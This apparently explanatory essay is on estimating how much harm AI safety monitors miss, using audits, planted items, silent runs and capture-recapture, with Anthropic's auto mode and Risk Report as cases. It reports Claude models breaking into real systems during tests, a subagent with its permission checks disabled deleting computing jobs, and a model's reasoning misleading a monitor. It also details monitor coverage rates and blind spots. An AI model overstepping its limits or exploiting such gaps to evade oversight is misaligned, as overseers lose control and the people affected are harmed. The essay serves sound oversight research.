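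In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that researchers still use. For each test result, it takes the share of checked people who turn out to be ill and applies that share to everyone with the same result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an invented group of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

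| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers (91%), but the corrected figure was 67 of 117 (57%).

The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the scan's recall would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%.

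The precision of an estimate depends more on how many misses the checks find than on the size of the study. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10%, mainly those with high test results. The corrected accuracy was about right on average, but individual estimates varied as much as those from a study of 100 people in which doctors checked everyone. One study of a cervical cancer test found no misses and reported 100% recall, but a single miss would have reduced that to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 misses and reported 65% recall, which would have changed by only about three percentage points with seven fewer misses or eight more.

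The correction also assumes that, among people with the same test result, other signs of illness don't affect whom doctors check. A monitoring company would break this assumption if it checked cleared conversations mainly after complaints. Those conversations are more likely to be harmful than other cleared ones, so scaling up from them would overestimate the number of misses. Choosing which cleared conversations to check at random avoids this problem.

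Flagged and cleared items should also be checked to the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test can look better than it is when researchers check positive results with a better method than they use for negative ones. If people judge the flagged conversations and a language model judges the cleared ones, any harm the language model overlooks will count as a correct clearance.

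### Four things to measure

A company can estimate its misses, and find out where they occur, in four steps:

1. Plant harmful items at the front of the live system and follow each one to the end.
2. Have people check a random sample of the items the system cleared.
3. Run every stage silently on a random sample of traffic, recording the verdicts without acting on them.
4. For each miss, record the first stage that cleared the item.

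Planted items give the most direct measure of the end-to-end miss rate, because the company already knows they are harmful. They have to enter before the first allow rule and look like ordinary traffic to every stage. The company also has to make sure nothing dangerous happens if one gets through.

Planted items can also reveal that a monitor isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers didn't run on traffic from the outside workers who give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and the recording of flags, so the logs contained no flags for reviewers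 to find. A planted request sent through the same platforms could have revealed the gap on the first day.

Planted items cover only the kinds of harm that testers have thought of. If testers copy past cases, the planted set will have the same gap as Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, which left out anything nobody had noticed. The company therefore also needs to check real traffic.

### An audit that finds nothing

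Suppose a system flags 5% of a million items, and staff confirm that 80 of the flagged items are harmful. They then check a random sample of 10,000 of the 950,000 cleared items and find nothing harmful.

This doesn't mean that recall is 100%. If a share p of the cleared items is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000.

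The 95% upper bound is therefore 0.03% of 950,000, or about 285 misses. Recall could be as low as 80/(80 + 285), or 22%. To show that recall was at least 90%, staff would have to check about 270,000 cleared items without finding a harmful one. At the earlier price of $2 a review, that would cost about $540,000.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every harmful item they review. If they missed 30%, as radiologists did with the cancers planted in ordinary screening, the upper bound would be about 407 misses and recall could be as low as 16%.

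Labelling a harmless item as harmful also distorts the estimate. Each harmful item in the sample stands for 95 in the cleared traffic, so one such mistake would add 95 misses. A second person should therefore confirm every miss the audit finds.

### Sampling by score

The filter's misses are probably concentrated just below its threshold, so checking more items there should find more misses. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.2 and the system has missed 100 harmful items, distributed as in the table. The company doesn't know the numbers in the third column. The weight is the number of cleared items that each checked item represents.

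| Filter score | Cleared items | Harmful items among them | Items checked | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 20,000 | 90 | 4,000 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 90,000 | 8 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Below 0.05 | 840,000 | 2 | 3,000 | 280 |

To estimate the total number of misses, the company multiplies the harmful items found in each band by that band's weight and adds the results:

estimated misses = Σ (weight × harmful items found).

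If the auditors find 18 harmful items in the top band and none elsewhere, the estimated number of misses is 18 × 5, or 90. Estimated recall is then 80/(80 + 90), or 47%, close to the true 44%. Without the weights, the company would wrongly treat the heavily checked top band as typical of all cleared traffic.

An audit that sampled all cleared items equally would find only one of the 100 misses on average. It would find none about a third of the time, and the standard error of its estimate would be 97 misses, compared with 34 for the audit by score. To reduce its standard error to 34, it would have to check about 76,000 items instead of 10,000.

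The narrower estimate depends on low-scoring items containing little harm. Even if none of 3,000 items sampled from the bottom band is harmful, the band could still contain about 840 misses, so the worst case is higher than the 285 from the equal sample. If the filter has a blind spot, such as requests in a language it handles badly, many misses could have very low scores. The company therefore needs another way to search the bottom band.

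### Running the other stages silently

A stronger classifier can search far more cleared items than people can. Suppose the company silently runs its second stage on 300,000 randomly chosen cleared items, and people read whatever it flags. At the earlier price of $0.002 an item, the computing costs $600. If the classifier flags 1% of the items, reading them costs another $6,000. The total of $6,600 is just under a third of the $20,000 it costs to have people read 10,000 items.

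If the readers find nothing harmful, the upper bound on misses depends on how many of the filter's misses the classifier can catch.

| Share of the filter's misses that the classifier catches | 95% upper bound on misses | Lowest recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 17 | 82% |
| 4% | 236 | 25% |

In the first row, the silent run does as much as a human audit of about 270,000 items. In the last row, it is hardly better than the audit of 10,000. The last row is plausible, since the language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested repeated 96% of a cheaper judge's confident errors. A company can get some idea of which row applies by running the classifier on planted items that the filter cleared.

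Silent runs can also use known incidents. Anthropic did this after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests online. Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had studied most closely. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught two and missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Three incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the replay revealed a specific weakness to fix.

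### Finding the stage responsible

Assigning each miss to the first stage that cleared the item shows where harm gets through, but it can make the later stages look better than they are. If the filter is assigned 100 misses and the classifier would have cleared 60 of the same items, improving the filter alone can prevent at most 40. The silent run measures how many of the filter's misses the classifier would also have cleared.

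The list of stages should include "not covered", since some traffic never reaches a monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the Risk Report, describes an Anthropic employee's agent that started subagents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Automated offline monitoring covered neither the agent nor the subagents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

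Anthropic's search for its cybersecurity incidents also missed one before the company checked any transcripts. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped find these transcripts had overlooked some that belonged in the set. Anthropic discovered the gap in August and found a fourth incident in the overlooked transcripts.

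It then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents was a useful test of the search, but four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would find incidents that look different.

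### Estimating misses from overlap

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals they can't see. Suppose they mark 100 fish in a lake, release them, and later catch another 100, of which 20 have marks. If marked fish are as easy to catch as the rest, about 20% of all the fish have marks, so the lake holds about 500.

The same reasoning works for two monitors that check the same items. If one catches n₁ harmful items, the other catches n₂, and both catch m of the same ones, the estimated total is

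N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers lets us check this estimate, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The testers blocked 143, auto mode blocked 937, and both blocked 137. The estimated total is 143 × 937/137, or 978. Together they caught 943, so the method predicts that both missed 35, but both actually missed 110.

The method would also put auto mode's miss rate at 4.2%, when it was 11.0%. It assumes that auto mode does equally well on commands the testers blocked and commands they approved. But auto mode caught 95.8% of the blocked commands and only 87.9% of the approved ones, presumably because some commands were more obviously dangerous to both the testers and auto mode. The correlation was just 0.09, but it was enough to make the method undercount the shared misses by about two-thirds. Chance is unlikely to explain the undercount, since the method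 predicted 35 shared misses with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 85, and the actual number was higher than that.

Monitors usually find the same items difficult, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A company could try to correct it with planted items. On those, it knows all four counts and can calculate the odds ratio,

(caught by both × missed by both) / (caught only by the first × caught only by the second).

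This ratio is 1 when the monitors' misses are independent and 3.1 in the tester study. Multiplying the prediction of 35 by 3.1 gives the true 110, but the match is this close only because the ratio was calculated from the same commands. On real traffic, the company would have to assume that the monitors' misses overlap as much as they do on planted items.

Capture–recapture doesn't work on the ordinary records of a cascade. The second stage can never catch an item that the filter missed, so the estimated number of items that escaped both would always be zero. To use the method, the company first has to run the second stage silently on items that the filter cleared.

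A recall figure can rest on a similar assumption even when nobody mentions capture–recapture. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it replies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% estimates true recall only if the classifier's flags are correct and self-assessment catches the same share of the harm that the classifier misses. Self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so measuring it against those methods' flags leaves out some harm.

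### What small test sets can support

Even a perfectly representative test set gives only an approximate miss rate. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for three of Anthropic's tests of auto mode. The counts in the first two rows are the published rates converted to counts and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Test | Misses | Harmful items | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
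| Overeager actions | 9 | 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 57 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 116 | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |

Auto mode could therefore miss anywhere from one in twelve overeager actions to nearly one in three. With four times as many actions and the same miss rate, the interval would be about 12% to 23%. A company that wants to know whether an update has reduced misses from 17% to 12% needs to test many more than 52 actions, or run both versions on the same actions and count those where the results differ.

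These intervals account only for random variation in which items end up in the test, not for the possibility that the test items are easier than real ones. The narrowest intervals in the table come from synthetic or staged items, while the 52 actions came from real work.

### What a monitoring report should publish

Outsiders need more than a recall figure to judge a monitoring system. The table lists what a company should publish and compares it with Anthropic's two main posts on auto mode (the engineering account and the announcement of the new default).

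| Figure | In the posts on auto mode |
|---|---|
| Share of traffic that each stage receives, including traffic that no monitor checks | Only that most actions never reach the classifier |
| False-alarm rate of each stage on ordinary traffic | Given for the filter and the whole chain |
| Miss rate of each stage and of the whole chain, with counts and intervals | Rates and test-set sizes, but no intervals |
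| Source of the harmful test items | Given |
| Number of cleared items audited, how staff chose them, and how many were harmful | Not given |
| Number of harmful items that each combination of monitors missed | Can be worked out for auto mode and the testers |
| Results for planted items in live use, and any periods when monitoring was off | Not given |

Anthropic has published rates for separate stages of auto mode, which show where it misses dangerous actions. The most important omission is an audit of the actions it cleared. Without one, the 17% can't be used to estimate how many dangerous actions get through in ordinary use.

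Anthropic published coverage figures for the monitoring of its own staff's AI use, but such figures are missing for auto mode. According to the security blog's summary, the August Risk Report gave the following rates.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---:|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
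| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to read. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all occurred in traffic checked at a rate of 0.2%.

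A rate of 0.2% can be enough to measure misses but not to catch most individual incidents. If the sample is random, each harmful item found stands for about 500, and the company can estimate the total as in an audit. But even a perfect monitor would catch only one in 500 of the harmful items. If Anthropic samples each call separately, an agent would have to make about 350 incriminating calls before the monitor had a 50% chance of receiving one. The inconsistent sampling in the last row is a problem for measurement too, because the company can't reliably calculate how many items each sampled one stands for. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

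In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

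METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could therefore judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but it couldn't check the miss rates against its own sample of transcripts. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review of the text.

Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has agreed to let METR interview employees and read transcripts, including some from outside the period when they occurred. An outside auditor with similar access to ordinary internal traffic could draw its own random sample of sessions that the monitoring had cleared and publish how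 many were harmful.
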